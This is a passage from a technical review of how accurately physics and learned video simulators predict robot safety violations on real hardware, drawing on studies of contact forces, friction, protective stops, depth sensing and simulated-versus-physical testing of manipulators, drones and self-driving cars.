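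The safety rates had so little room to vary that they were likely to be close in simulation and on hardware, whatever the quality of the simulator. Without seeing the simulator, someone could have guessed 97% for any of these methods and been within three percentage points of its simulated rate. The physical safety rate also depends on a model, since He and colleagues computed it from the same network and the same simplified equations of motion. The agreement shows that the policy reacted to small sensor errors about as steadily in the laboratory as in simulation. This is a property of the policy and only weak evidence about the simulator.

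The physical trials also tested only one policy, so we cannot compute a correlation or ranking, or tell whether the simulator would have given a dangerous policy a low safety rate. A simulator that gave every policy a safety rate of 99% would also have passed this test. A more informative test would include one of the methods that often crashed in simulation and compare collisions per run, or per metre driven, between simulation and the physical trials.

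## Where simulators depart from physical robots

When a simulator and a robot give different violation counts, like the 0 and 53 in Peng and colleagues' shifted Clutter scenes, testers can't identify the cause from the counts alone. The well-known likely sources are errors in how the simulator models contact, friction, motors, emergency stops, cameras and people. These errors can make a robot look safer or more dangerous than it is, and a single error can do both on different safety measures.

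### A wheelchair that could not tip

Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, trained AIREC, a humanoid robot on a mobile base, to lift a person out of bed and lower them into a wheelchair. The policy learned by trial and error in Isaac Lab, using a jointed human figure made of spheres and cylinders. The researchers then replayed its simulated motions on the physical robot with a 15-kilogram medical mannequin, and the robot completed the transfer without human intervention. Their appendix lists the mismatches they encountered.

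One of them was the wheelchair, which the researchers had fixed in place in the simulation. Some policies learned to push hard against it to help get the person into the seat. This worked in simulation because the chair could not move, but the same push would have tipped the real one. (Habitat's policies learned to slide along walls for a similar reason.)

Tipping an empty chair takes little force. The chair tips when the force of the push times its height above the floor exceeds the chair's weight times the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the wheels it would tip over. If the chair weighs 15 kilograms, that distance is 20 centimetres, and the robot pushes 60 centimetres above the floor, a push of roughly 49 N is enough.

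The simulated probability of tipping was exactly zero, so more rollouts could not have exposed the problem. But the simulator computed the force on the chair, and a developer who compared it with 49 N would have found the problem without any hardware. If a violation never occurs in simulation, it is worth checking whether the simulated scene allows it.

Miller and colleagues solved the problem by enlarging the invisible shape that the engine uses for the chair's collisions. The policy then learned to keep further away, and the physical robot no longer touched the chair. The enlarged shape is fine for training, but it makes the simulator less accurate. It would overstate how often the arm hits the chair, so a developer would need to restore the true shape before estimating that rate.

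### Contact and impact

When two hard objects collide, they deform slightly, and the force between them rises and falls within milliseconds. Robot simulators usually let the objects overlap a little and then push them apart, rather than modelling this process in detail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common approaches. MuJoCo treats contact as soft and removes the overlap over several physics steps. PhysX, the engine behind Isaac Lab, treats contact as hard and removes the overlap within one step, up to a maximum speed.

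Drake, another engine, uses a spring with damping. If $\delta$ is the depth of the overlap and $\dot\delta$ the speed at which it grows, the contact force is

$$f = k\,\delta\,(1 + b\,\dot\delta),$$

where $k$ is the stiffness and $b$ sets the damping. Without damping, an object of mass $m$ that hits a fixed surface at speed $v$ produces a peak force of

$$F_{\max} = v\sqrt{km}.$$

The simulated peak force depends on a stiffness that somebody has to choose. If the stiffness is wrong by a factor of 100, the force is wrong by a factor of 10.

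Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared three engines with 550 real tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the cube's path. They also used a tilting surface to measure the real friction coefficient, which was 0.18.

| Engine | Average position error (share of cube width) | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
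|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |

Acosta and colleagues tested Drake and MuJoCo on 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Both engines closely matched how the robot's body slowed down during the 50 milliseconds around landing, which shows that simulators can reproduce the overall motion in an impact.

The engines' fit to the tosses is limited evidence about force, because they fitted about equally well at any stiffness above a threshold. With Drake's best-fitting stiffness of 10,800 newtons per metre, the undamped formula gives a peak force of 63 N for the 0.37-kilogram cube at 1 metre per second. At 100,000 newtons per metre, the top of the range searched, it gives 192 N, yet the cube's path might look much the same. A developer therefore can't validate a force limit by checking that objects end up in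 the right place.

The engines also made errors that matter for particular hazards. Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce. This usually changed the cube's position only slightly, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and came to rest on a different face. In the same way, a knocked glass may stay upright in simulation but fall over in reality. MuJoCo produced longer contacts with lower peak forces than the other two, which makes a robot's impacts look gentler.

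When Cassie landed on its heels, the simulated body twisted more than the real one. This may be because both engines apply contact forces at single points, whereas a real foot pad resists twisting. For the same reason, a simulated plate held at its edge could swing too much, making the robot seem to spill more than it does. MuJoCo has an optional setting that adds resistance to twisting.

Later results are mixed. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) fitted MuJoCo's contact parameters to real motion and reduced the average error on test trajectories from 1.14 to 0.73, but a gap remained. *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026) compared a robot finger tapping a surface three times in MuJoCo and on hardware, with the same commands and controller settings. The forces typically differed by about 5.3 N. That error hardly matters against a limit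 of 140 N for a trapped hand, but it could decide whether an egg breaks. The comparison covers only one finger and one sequence of taps.

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports much closer agreement. The researchers pressed each fingertip of a robot hand with a range of forces, in simulation and in reality, to calibrate the simulator. When the hand then turned an object, the contact forces were distributed similarly in both settings. This suggests that simulated forces can be accurate if developers calibrate them against measured forces and not only against motion.

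Real impacts are difficult to measure because the robot arm vibrates afterwards, its contact points rarely touch at exactly the same moment, and its controller immediately starts to correct the motion. Comparing simulated and measured speeds directly can therefore be misleading. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) uses the controller to validate predictions of how a robot's speed jumps when it hits something. The controller was given the predicted speed as its target after the impact, and the researchers measured how hard it had to work to reach that speed, since a good prediction leaves little to correct.

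#### Time steps and false contacts

A simulator's numerical method can change the simulated forces without changing the result of the task. *GS-Playground* (2026) compared two of MuJoCo's integrators, the routines that advance the scene by one time step, on a gripper holding an object. The object stayed in the grip with both, but the force supporting it oscillated strongly with one and stayed close to the object's weight with the other. A test for drops would pass with either integrator, but a test for excessive force might fail because of this software setting.

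A simulation time step that is too long can also make a robot look more likely to drop objects than it is. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an older comparison in which physics engines with too long a step behaved as if the physics had changed, and the object fell out of the grip.

Zhou and colleagues traced one recorded failure to the physics engine, PhysX. A policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. A fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection had caused the engine to register a deep overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall when they were not touching. For this task, the typical false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. Removing an overlap of that size in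 one 4-millisecond step requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

On five tasks that involve putting objects into or onto thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained such an event. With a smaller threshold, the events disappeared and the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts instead of 89. A safety monitor would probably have recorded each flying can as a dropped object, or as a collision if it hit a simulated diner, making a careful policy look dangerous.

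Limiting how fast the engine pushes objects apart can stop it from throwing them, but has drawbacks. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 positions in the basket without a robot. PhysX threw it out in 91% of them at the benchmark's settings and in none with a limit of 0.1 metres per second, but the limit increased the time needed to remove an overlap from 2.6 to 169 milliseconds. When they ran new rollouts with a speed limit throughout, LingBot-VA's success rate on one task fell from 87.5% to 50%, perhaps because the limit also softened contacts that the task needs. Correcting the faulty threshold is better because it does not affect genuine contacts.

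### Friction, soft objects and liquids

Most engines use some version of Coulomb's rule, under which two surfaces start to slide when the sideways force exceeds the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the force pressing them together. A gripper with two fingers can therefore hold a glass of mass $m$ if each finger presses with at least

$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

Acosta and colleagues' best-fitting coefficients show how an error in $\mu$ affects drops. For a 300-gram glass, the measured value of 0.18 requires 8.2 N per finger. Bullet's fitted value of 0.36 requires only 4.1 N, and Drake's 0.10 requires 14.7 N. A policy that squeezes with 6 N would hold the glass in Bullet and drop it on hardware. Each value was the best choice for reproducing a sliding, tumbling cube in its own engine, probably because it made up for other errors there. It does not follow that the value suits a grip. (Acrylic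 on wood only serves as an example here, since rubber pads on glass have a different coefficient.)

*Simulation-Ready Cluttered Scene Estimation via Physics-aware Joint Shape and Pose Optimization* (2026) notes that MuJoCo's default contact model lets objects slip gradually. A cup that a real gripper would hold still may creep downwards during a long simulated carry, so the simulation would overstate how often the robot drops objects. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite problem in RoboLab, a benchmark that runs on PhysX, where some objects stuck to an open gripper. Sticking makes accidental drops less likely, so the robot would look safer than it is.

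Developers sometimes disable slipping on purpose. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick small objects out of a person's palm. Their simulator joins the object rigidly to the robot during the lift, which is reasonable because they were studying the force on the hand. But an attached object can't slip, so, as with the fixed wheelchair, the simulated rate is zero whatever the policy does.

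Soft objects are even harder to simulate because their shape changes under load. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues write in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) that even advanced surgical simulators lack realistic models of tissue made of several materials. Physics-based simulators also need each material's properties as input, and these vary between patients. Real flesh spreads force over an area, so a stiff simulated hand at the table that takes the whole force at one point can't be used to calculate the pressure, which the standards limit separately from force.

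Peng and colleagues measure spills by counting the simulated liquid particles that leave the bowl. A trickle down the outside of a bowl may be thinner than a single particle, so simulators of this type will probably miss small spills. Missing them matters little if the spill threshold is 15% of the liquid, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that no hot soup reaches a diner's arm.

### Motors, delay and hidden controllers

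A policy seldom drives the motors directly. Miller and colleagues' policy outputs small changes to 35 joint positions, 30 times a second, and a faster low-level controller turns them into torques. In the simulator, that controller follows the formula

$$\tau = K_p(\theta_{\text{cmd}} - \theta) - K_d\,\dot\theta,$$

where $\theta_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded joint angle, $\theta$ the actual angle and $\dot\theta$ its rate of change. It acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, with some damping. The physical robot uses a different controller, and the researchers did not know its exact equation.

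In a comparison of one rollout, the physical joints followed their commands with a small lag, but their torques differed substantially from the simulated ones, and the mismatch grew with speed. Checking only the arm's path would have missed this error, which matters for safety because an error of 20 newton-metres at the shoulder corresponds to 40 newtons at a hand half a metre away. Whether the simulator overestimates or underestimates the force depends on the two controllers. If the real controller is stiffer than the simulated one, the real arm presses harder when something blocks it, so the simulation makes the robot look safer than it is.

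Miller and colleagues reduced the mismatch by replaying the motions at a third of their original speed, which gives the arm a ninth of the kinetic energy. The physical trials were therefore gentler than the simulated rollouts, and low forces in the physical trials would not have confirmed the forces the simulator predicted at full speed.

The researchers also replayed the motions open-loop, meaning the robot carried out a recorded series of commands without the policy reacting to anything. The same recording did not always give the same outcome. Some replays failed, but the researchers give no counts. They correctly describe the trials as proof that the motion is physically possible, not as a validation of the policy.

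A simulator often pauses the scene while the neural network computes the robot's next action, but in the real world a dropped glass keeps falling. If the computation takes 0.2 seconds, a glass that slips just as it begins will fall almost 20 centimetres before the robot can respond. A simulator that leaves out this delay makes the robot look better at catching its mistakes than it is. Developers can measure the delay on the physical robot and make the simulated one wait just as long.

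### Protective stops

AIREC halts when its own monitoring detects that it may tip over. It computes the zero-moment point, the point on the floor where the ground's support effectively acts. For a robot whose centre of mass stays at height $z$, that point is at

$$p = x - \frac{z\,\ddot{x}}{g},$$

where $x$ is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, $\ddot{x}$ its acceleration and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The robot stops if $p$ leaves a square of 12 by 12 centimetres. If the centre of mass is 80 centimetres up (an assumed height) and above the middle of the square, an acceleration of just 0.74 metres per second squared is enough. Miller and colleagues added the same rule to the simulator, ended any rollout that broke it and gave the policy a large penalty. Slowing the replay also helped here, because it cut accelerations to a ninth.

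Miller and colleagues could not solve a problem with a second set of stops. The real robot halts when a commanded torque or a joint's position error exceeds its limit, which often happened as it lowered the mannequin into the chair. In the simulator, a motor that reached its torque limit kept pushing at that limit, so the rollout continued.

A simulator that omits the robot's automatic stops can misjudge safety in two ways. It overstates the force in a collision, because the simulated robot keeps pressing after the real one would have halted. It also misses hazards caused by stopping. A real robot that stops halfway through a transfer leaves a person hanging in its arms above a wheelchair, while the simulator counts the same run as a safe success. Developers can apply the robot's stop rules to the torques and positions logged in simulation, then count how many runs the real robot would have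 interrupted and at what stage.

Human operators also stop robots, which leaves gaps in the physical record. The robot touched something in three of Kim and colleagues' eight pavement deliveries. Where the operator had stopped the robot, Kim and colleagues estimated the impulse it would have delivered. For one of these collisions, they used 50 newton-seconds, the value from an earlier collision with a plant. Such estimates are reasonable for a rough cost calculation, but they can't validate simulated impulses because they aren't measurements.

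### Cameras and depth

A simulated camera draws the scene from known shapes, materials and lights, while a real camera's image also has glare, blur and surfaces that nobody modelled. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, says that closing this visual gap can take months of expert work. In Li and colleagues' drawer task, changing only the images made the simulator far less predictive.

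The effect on measured safety depends on how the policy responds to unfamiliar images. A policy that hesitates when the rendering is crude touches fewer objects and appears safer in simulation, but one that misjudges where a cup is knocks over more. This is another reason to record engagement both in simulation and on the physical robot.

Depth errors are easier to predict. A simulator computes the exact distance to every surface, including the side of a wine glass. Many real depth cameras rely on infrared light, which partly passes through glass, so they return either no reading or the distance to the table behind the glass. A policy that uses depth can therefore avoid every glass in simulation but hit one on hardware. Developers can degrade the simulated readings to match by deleting those that fall on glass and adding the noise they measure with the real camera.

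Some policies need no camera in simulation because the simulator gives them the information they need. Miller and colleagues' policy, for example, received the positions of the person's shoulders, thighs and waist this way. On a ward, the robot would have to estimate those positions while blankets and its own arms blocked its view, and it would make errors that the simulated rollouts don't include.

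### People

Simulated people are usually far simpler than real ones. In Mulkana and colleagues' simulator, the person is a flat plate that weighs half a kilogram. Its position changes between episodes, but it has no fingers and never reacts. The researchers set a 50 N limit for force on the hand. They then ran physical trials with 12 volunteers, who held out five objects in two positions, three times each, making 360 handovers.

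| | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 360 |
| Safety filter that limits speed | No | Yes |
| Force on the hand | Average 9.9 N, standard deviation 14.7 N | Highest force below 7 N in 95% of trials, below 10 N in all |
| Forces above 50 N | One (given as a rate of 0.2%) | None |

The average simulated force was about as high as the highest physical one. The simulator may overestimate force, but the trials were not matched. The physical arm had a filter that limited its kinetic energy, and the volunteers had instructions to be cautious. The arm also missed its target by more than a centimetre in half of 30 separate reaching tests, and some volunteers moved their hands to help it complete the pickup. The forces differed noticeably from person to person. The low physical readings are good evidence that this robot is gentle with careful adults who are watching it, but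 much weaker evidence that it would be gentle with a diner distracted by a phone.

There were also too few trials to show whether the simulated rate is right. If the handovers were independent, no violations in 360 would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.8% on the violation rate, which is above the simulated rate.

Using the filter still requires knowing how hands behave. The filter keeps the gripper's kinetic energy below 0.30 joules, and Mulkana and colleagues argue that this also limits the force. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$ that absorbs all the energy $E$, the peak force is $\sqrt{2Ek}$. At a stiffness of 4.2 newtons per millimetre, 0.30 joules gives 50 newtons, but at 50 newtons per millimetre it gives 173 newtons. The energy limit therefore guarantees a force limit only if the contact is soft enough. A free hand also absorbs less energy than a trapped one because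 it can move away.

To represent involuntary movement, Miller and colleagues applied random forces of 300 to 500 N to the simulated person's chest in some training runs, with a 10% chance at each time step. The resulting policy held the person more tightly, which should reduce falls but may increase the pressure on the person's body. Random pushes don't represent most deliberate movements, such as grabbing an armrest or trying to stand up. For the physical trials, the researchers simplified the person further by loosely tying the mannequin's wrists and knees together.

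A simulated person who never reacts can make a robot look either more or less dangerous than it is. Real people pull their hands back, which prevents some collisions that the simulator counts. They also reach for things like a falling glass, which can cause collisions that the simulator misses. Developers can't tell which effect is larger without observing people around the robot, and volunteers in a laboratory are likely to behave better than the public.

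### Simulators learned from video

Some recent simulators don't calculate physics at all. They are neural networks trained on recordings of a robot, and they predict what its cameras will see next. If $o_t$ is the image at time $t$ and $a_t$ the robot's action, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* writes the prediction as

$$\hat{o}_t = f(o_{t-N:t-1},\, a_{t-N:t-1}),$$

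which means that the network $f$ uses the last $N$ images and actions. A rollout starts from a real photograph. The policy looks at it and chooses actions, the network generates the images that should follow, and the policy chooses its next actions from those. Zbinden and colleagues' network generates twelve images at a time. At the end, a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded, or a second network does.

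A learned video model avoids several of the problems above. Nobody has to specify the friction of a needle or the stiffness of a gallbladder, and the images look real because the network learned from real ones. But the output is only video, with no contact forces, so testers can use it to look for drops and visible collisions but not to check a force limit in newtons. Errors can also build up, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next.

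#### Why missing failures can lead to optimism

Suppose every recording shows an expert picking up a needle. Whenever the gripper closes near the needle, the needle moves with it. A network can predict these recordings well by learning that rule, without learning that the jaws have to be around the needle. When a clumsy policy then closes the gripper slightly to one side, which never happens in the recordings, the network still predicts that the needle will rise. Zbinden and colleagues saw this happen, with needles snapping into misaligned grippers.

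They tested the explanation by training two versions of their network, one with recordings of failed attempts and one without. Three VLAs, each at two stages of training, then attempted four suturing tasks on a practice pad. They attempted each task ten times on a surgical robot and ten times in each version of the network.

| | With failed attempts | Without failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement of success (percentage points) | 14.0 | 32.5 |
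| Average correlation with the robot | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| MMRV | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Leaving out the failures more than doubled the overstatement but barely affected the ranking score. The experiment is small, but it supports the explanation well because the two versions differed mainly in the choice of recordings.

Safety violations are probably affected more than task failures, because recordings of experts contain some fumbled needles but very few broken glasses, and laboratories can't safely record robots hitting people at full speed. Adding failed attempts at the task doesn't supply the missing examples of safety violations. The size of the resulting error is unknown, because none of the comparisons here correlated violation rates in simulation with those on physical robots.

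#### How well the predictions matched

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* trained its simulator on about 600 episodes of "play" per task, in which a person moves the robot and objects around without performing the task as an expert would. These recordings probably include more misses than expert demonstrations. The paper tested four kinds of policy on pushing, threading a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping, from 20 matched starting positions per task. The Gemini Robotics Team adapted Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator, to a two-armed robot and compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks.

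| Study | Agreement on task performance | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Zbinden and colleagues | Correlation 0.72 over all policies and tasks | Success overstated by 14 points |
| *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* | Strong correlation on all four tasks, by its own account | Slightly overstated on three of the four |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Accurate ranking and strong correlation, by its own account | Success understated |

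In Zbinden and colleagues' study, agreement between the simulator and the robot varied by task. The correlation was 0.84 for tying a knot but only 0.47 for passing the needle from one gripper to the other. The researchers also tried three steps of a gallbladder removal on pig tissue, where one policy succeeded in seven of nine attempts on the robot and eight of nine in the video. This result is encouraging, but nine attempts are far too few to establish a success rate.

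The Veo result shows that learned simulators aren't always optimistic. One possible reason is that prediction errors can also turn a successful run into a failure. The Gemini Robotics Team shows an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles another one, and says that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. Zbinden and colleagues likewise saw needles fall out of perfect grasps, though less often than the opposite error. Developers therefore have to measure the direction of the error for each network rather than correct for optimism by a standard amount.

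The scoring rule also affects the measured gap between simulator and physical robot. Zbinden and colleagues' automatic scorer counts a rollout as failed if something physically impossible happens before the robot succeeds, such as the gripper passing through an object. This is sensible for measuring success rates, but it is unclear whether a safety test should count a gripper passing through a cup as a collision. Testers should therefore record impossible events as a separate outcome.

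#### Looking for unsafe behaviour in generated video

The Gemini Robotics Team also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour. They generated tabletop scenes and instructions, then filtered them with another AI model. They kept only scenes that contained a hazard and where working out the safe action required both the image and the instruction. They edited the hazards into images, ran the policy in the generated video and watched what it did.

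In one simulated video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. When the team rebuilt both scenes with props, the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

These examples show that a video simulator can reveal a real hazard before anyone is at risk. They don't show how often it does so, because *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* does not report how many scenes the team generated, how many led to unsafe behaviour or how many of those they tried on hardware. Both hazards came mainly from where the policy moved the robot, which a video can show without accurate contact physics. The video of the red block can show that the gripper reaches the hand, but not whether it presses with 5 N or 150 N.

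## Whether failures found in simulation recur on hardware

The two hazards that the Gemini Robotics Team restaged with props show that some simulated failures also happen on a real robot. They can't show how many real failures the simulator misses, because the robot had already failed in both scenes in simulation. To find that out, testers also have to run the real robot in scenes where it behaved safely in simulation.

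### Testing in both directions

Each way of choosing tests fills in a different part of the two-by-two table of verdicts. As before, $a$ counts cases that fail in both settings, $b$ false alarms, $c$ missed failures and $d$ cases that are safe in both.

| Test | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Rerun simulated failures on the robot | Share of simulated failures that are real, $a/(a+b)$ |
| Rerun simulated passes on the robot | Share of simulated passes that fail in reality, $c/(c+d)$ |
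| Rebuild physical failures in the simulator | Share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, $a/(a+c)$ |

Rerunning only the simulated failures on the robot doesn't show how many real failures the simulator missed. Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 table layouts, finds violations in 50 and reruns those 50 on the robot, where 40 recur, so 80% of the simulated failures are real. The simulator has found every dangerous layout if the robot is safe in the other 950, but only 40 out of 200 if the robot would break something in 160 of them. The reruns give the same result in either case because they include none of the 950.

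Peng and colleagues' shifted Clutter scenes produced no failures in simulation but 53 violations on the robot, so a tester who reran only simulated failures would have missed them all.

Recreating physical failures in simulation is the most direct way to check for failures the simulator misses. These physical failures have to come from ordinary use, or from physical tests chosen without regard to the simulated result. If testers ran only scenarios on the robot that had already failed in simulation, the simulator would appear to reproduce every physical failure they found. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool for drones that recreates real test flights in simulation and then generates harder variants of them.

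Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in tests of self-driving vehicles. About three-quarters of the studies try to reduce the gap, mostly by making traffic scenes or sensor data more realistic. The review warns that a smaller gap does not by itself mean that simulated and physical tests reach the same verdict.

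*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested the software of a search-and-rescue drone in 11,160 simulated flights, varying the timing of the pilot's commands, the wind and the errors in satellite positioning. Something went wrong in 77 flights, and the researchers grouped the failures into eleven kinds. Three were mistakes in the rules for judging the flights. Of the other eight, the researchers left out one that they could not reproduce outdoors and one that was too dangerous to try.

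Four of the remaining six failures recurred in real flights, and in one of them the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The two that did not recur both involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a response when the drone crosses it. After crossing the boundary, the simulated drone did not switch to manual control when the pilot requested it, but the real drone did.

With only six tests, the 95% interval for the share of failures that recur on hardware is 22% to 96%. The simulated search was still worthwhile, because the development team had found only one of these faults in 18 months that included hundreds of real flights. But *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* does not report repeating outdoors any of the roughly 11,000 simulated flights that passed, so it gives no estimate of how many failures the simulation missed.

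### Why a search finds the simulator's own errors

Developers often look for failures with a search program, which changes the test conditions, keeps the versions with the smallest simulated safety margins and changes those again. A margin can be small because the scene is dangerous or because the simulator models it inaccurately, and the program can't separate the two cases.

Let $R$ be the arm's real clearance from a diner in a given layout, and let the simulated clearance be $S = R + E$, where $E$ is the simulator's error. If $R$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_E$, and if the error is zero on average and $R$ averages $\mu$, then

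$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,(s - \mu).$$

Suppose the average clearance is 20 centimetres and both standard deviations are 5 centimetres. A search finds a layout with a simulated clearance of zero. The fraction is one-half, so the expected real clearance is 10 centimetres and the chance of real contact is about 0.2%. The simulator is right on average over all layouts, but it underestimates the clearance by about 10 centimetres in the layouts the search selects.

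Occasional large simulation errors make this worse. A search for the hardest impact would favour events like the can that flew out of the basket in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, because the can moved faster than anything on a real table does.

One way to filter out false failures is to rerun each failing test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of the simulators it uses. This removes failures caused by an error in one simulator, but not those caused by errors that all three share, and it would discard a real failure that only one of them models correctly. For a safety argument, it is therefore better to test a case on hardware than to drop it when the simulators disagree.

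Failures found by search can also transfer well to hardware. Goel, Wang and colleagues (*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, 2025) searched for small changes in an object's shape that would make a policy fail. They 3D-printed two of the altered shapes for a plug-insertion policy and ran 40 physical trials with each.

| Plug | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
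| Original | 96% | 90% |
| First altered shape | 25% | 22.5% |
| Second altered shape | 45% | 55% |

A grasping program's success rate on hardware fell from 80% to 30% with an altered mustard bottle, and from 90% to 35% with an altered screwdriver. The failures probably recurred partly because the search varied only geometry, which a simulator can represent accurately and a 3D printer can copy. Scoring each shape over many starting positions probably also helped, because it limited the effect of any single freak event. Goel and colleagues caution that such transfer can't be assumed for every task and object. They tested four altered shapes, all chosen because they caused failures in simulation, and measured failed tasks, not damage.

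### A full-size car on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, reran both simulated failures and simulated passes. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and walks on. Each case has three settings: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The car is safe if its centre stays more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. (The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre.)

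About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases broke the rule. The researchers repeated seven of the cases on a test track, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Two of the seven had failed in simulation. Three were marginal passes, with settings close to those of failures, and two were robust passes, with settings close only to those of other passes.

| Simulated result | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
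|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginal pass | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Robust pass | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On hardware, 62.5% of the runs of cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe, compared with 7% for cases that had passed. The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs of cases that had failed in simulation. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which cases to test on hardware.

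Passes were so much more common than failures in simulation that even a 7% rate of unsafe passes could mean the simulator missed more failures than it found. If one in 15 of the nearly 1,270 passing cases were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 85 failures. It would have found about 16 if five in eight of the 26 or so failing cases were also unsafe on the track. The true number of missed failures is probably lower, since the researchers deliberately chose some passes near failures, but 15 runs are too few to be sure.

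In the one failure that simulation missed, the simulated car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven cases. On the track, the car came within 1.94 metres in one of three runs. A tester who repeated simulated passes on the track in order of distance, smallest first, would have left this case until almost last. Fremont and colleagues included it because its settings were close to those of simulated failures.

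Results also varied widely between runs of the same case. In five runs of one marginal pass, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, perhaps partly because an operator started the dummy by hand after a countdown. One of the failure cases was unsafe in two runs out of four, apparently for different reasons. In one, the car's software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the other, it planned badly, switching between giving way and going ahead. A failure that recurs on hardware therefore doesn't confirm that the simulator was right about its cause.

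The researchers also used the recorded timings from four track runs, including the collision, to recreate each run five times in simulation. The simulated paths differed from the real path 1.5 to 5 times as much as they differed from one another, so chance variation within the simulation doesn't explain the gap. The researchers compared paths, not verdicts, so this doesn't show how often the simulated car would have hit the dummy again.

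Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half-day. Because physical testing takes this much time and labour, most tests passed in simulation will never be repeated on hardware.

### The Donkey Car study

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared many more cases using a much smaller vehicle, a 1:16-scale electric car called the Donkey Car. It drove round an 11-metre indoor track, and its digital twin drove round a simulated copy. Three neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, steered from camera images. The researchers trained one version of each network on simulated laps and another on real laps. All six versions drove 50 undisturbed laps without leaving the track.

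In these laps, the steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and on the physical car. The car's sideways position on the track did not match for any of the three networks, and the real car followed a more jagged path. Noisier images and the delay between a command and the wheels' response may be the cause. Someone who compared only the networks' outputs would have concluded that the simulator matched reality. (The real car had no position sensor, so another network estimated its position from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.)

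The researchers then altered the camera images during driving with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, at five strengths each. Testing these on three networks gave 285 configurations. Another 36 configurations used adversarial images, which contain a pattern calculated to push the steering to one side. The researchers ran each configuration for one lap in simulation and one on the real track, for a total of 642 runs. Each run received a severity score from 0, for a clean lap, to 15, for leaving the track early and not returning.

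| Images | Pairs | Equal severity | Worse on the real car | Worse in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 285 | 165 (58%) | 76 (27%) | 44 (15%) |
| Adversarial | 36 | 20 (56%) | 0 | 16 (44%) |

For corrupted images, the simulator was more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. But each configuration had only one lap in simulation and one on hardware, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. A bigger problem is that the simulated and physical runs used separately trained networks, so a difference in severity could come from the networks rather than the simulator.

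Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can test adversarial images in simulation alone. The zero in the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. DAVE-2 accounts for 12 of the 36 pairs, and it already had the maximum severity in every simulated run, so the real car could not have done worse. The researchers also calculated the patterns separately for each trained network, so the simulated and real cars faced different attacks. In a newer study of a robot arm, *Beyond the Patch* (2026), patterned objects designed in simulation still misled the policy when the researchers printed them and placed them in front of a real robot. The objects were only slightly less effective than in simulation.

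#### Choosing tests by uncertainty

In the Donkey Car study, 86 configurations passed in simulation, and 25 of those failed on the real car. In 21 of the 25, the car left the track and could not return. The researchers asked whether they could have predicted these failures from data from the simulated runs.

Their best signal was the network's uncertainty. They fed each camera image to the network 64 times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and measured how much the steering angle varied. A network that has learned to handle an image well should give nearly the same angle each time. They then selected the simulated runs that had passed but whose uncertainty was above the median for all simulated runs.

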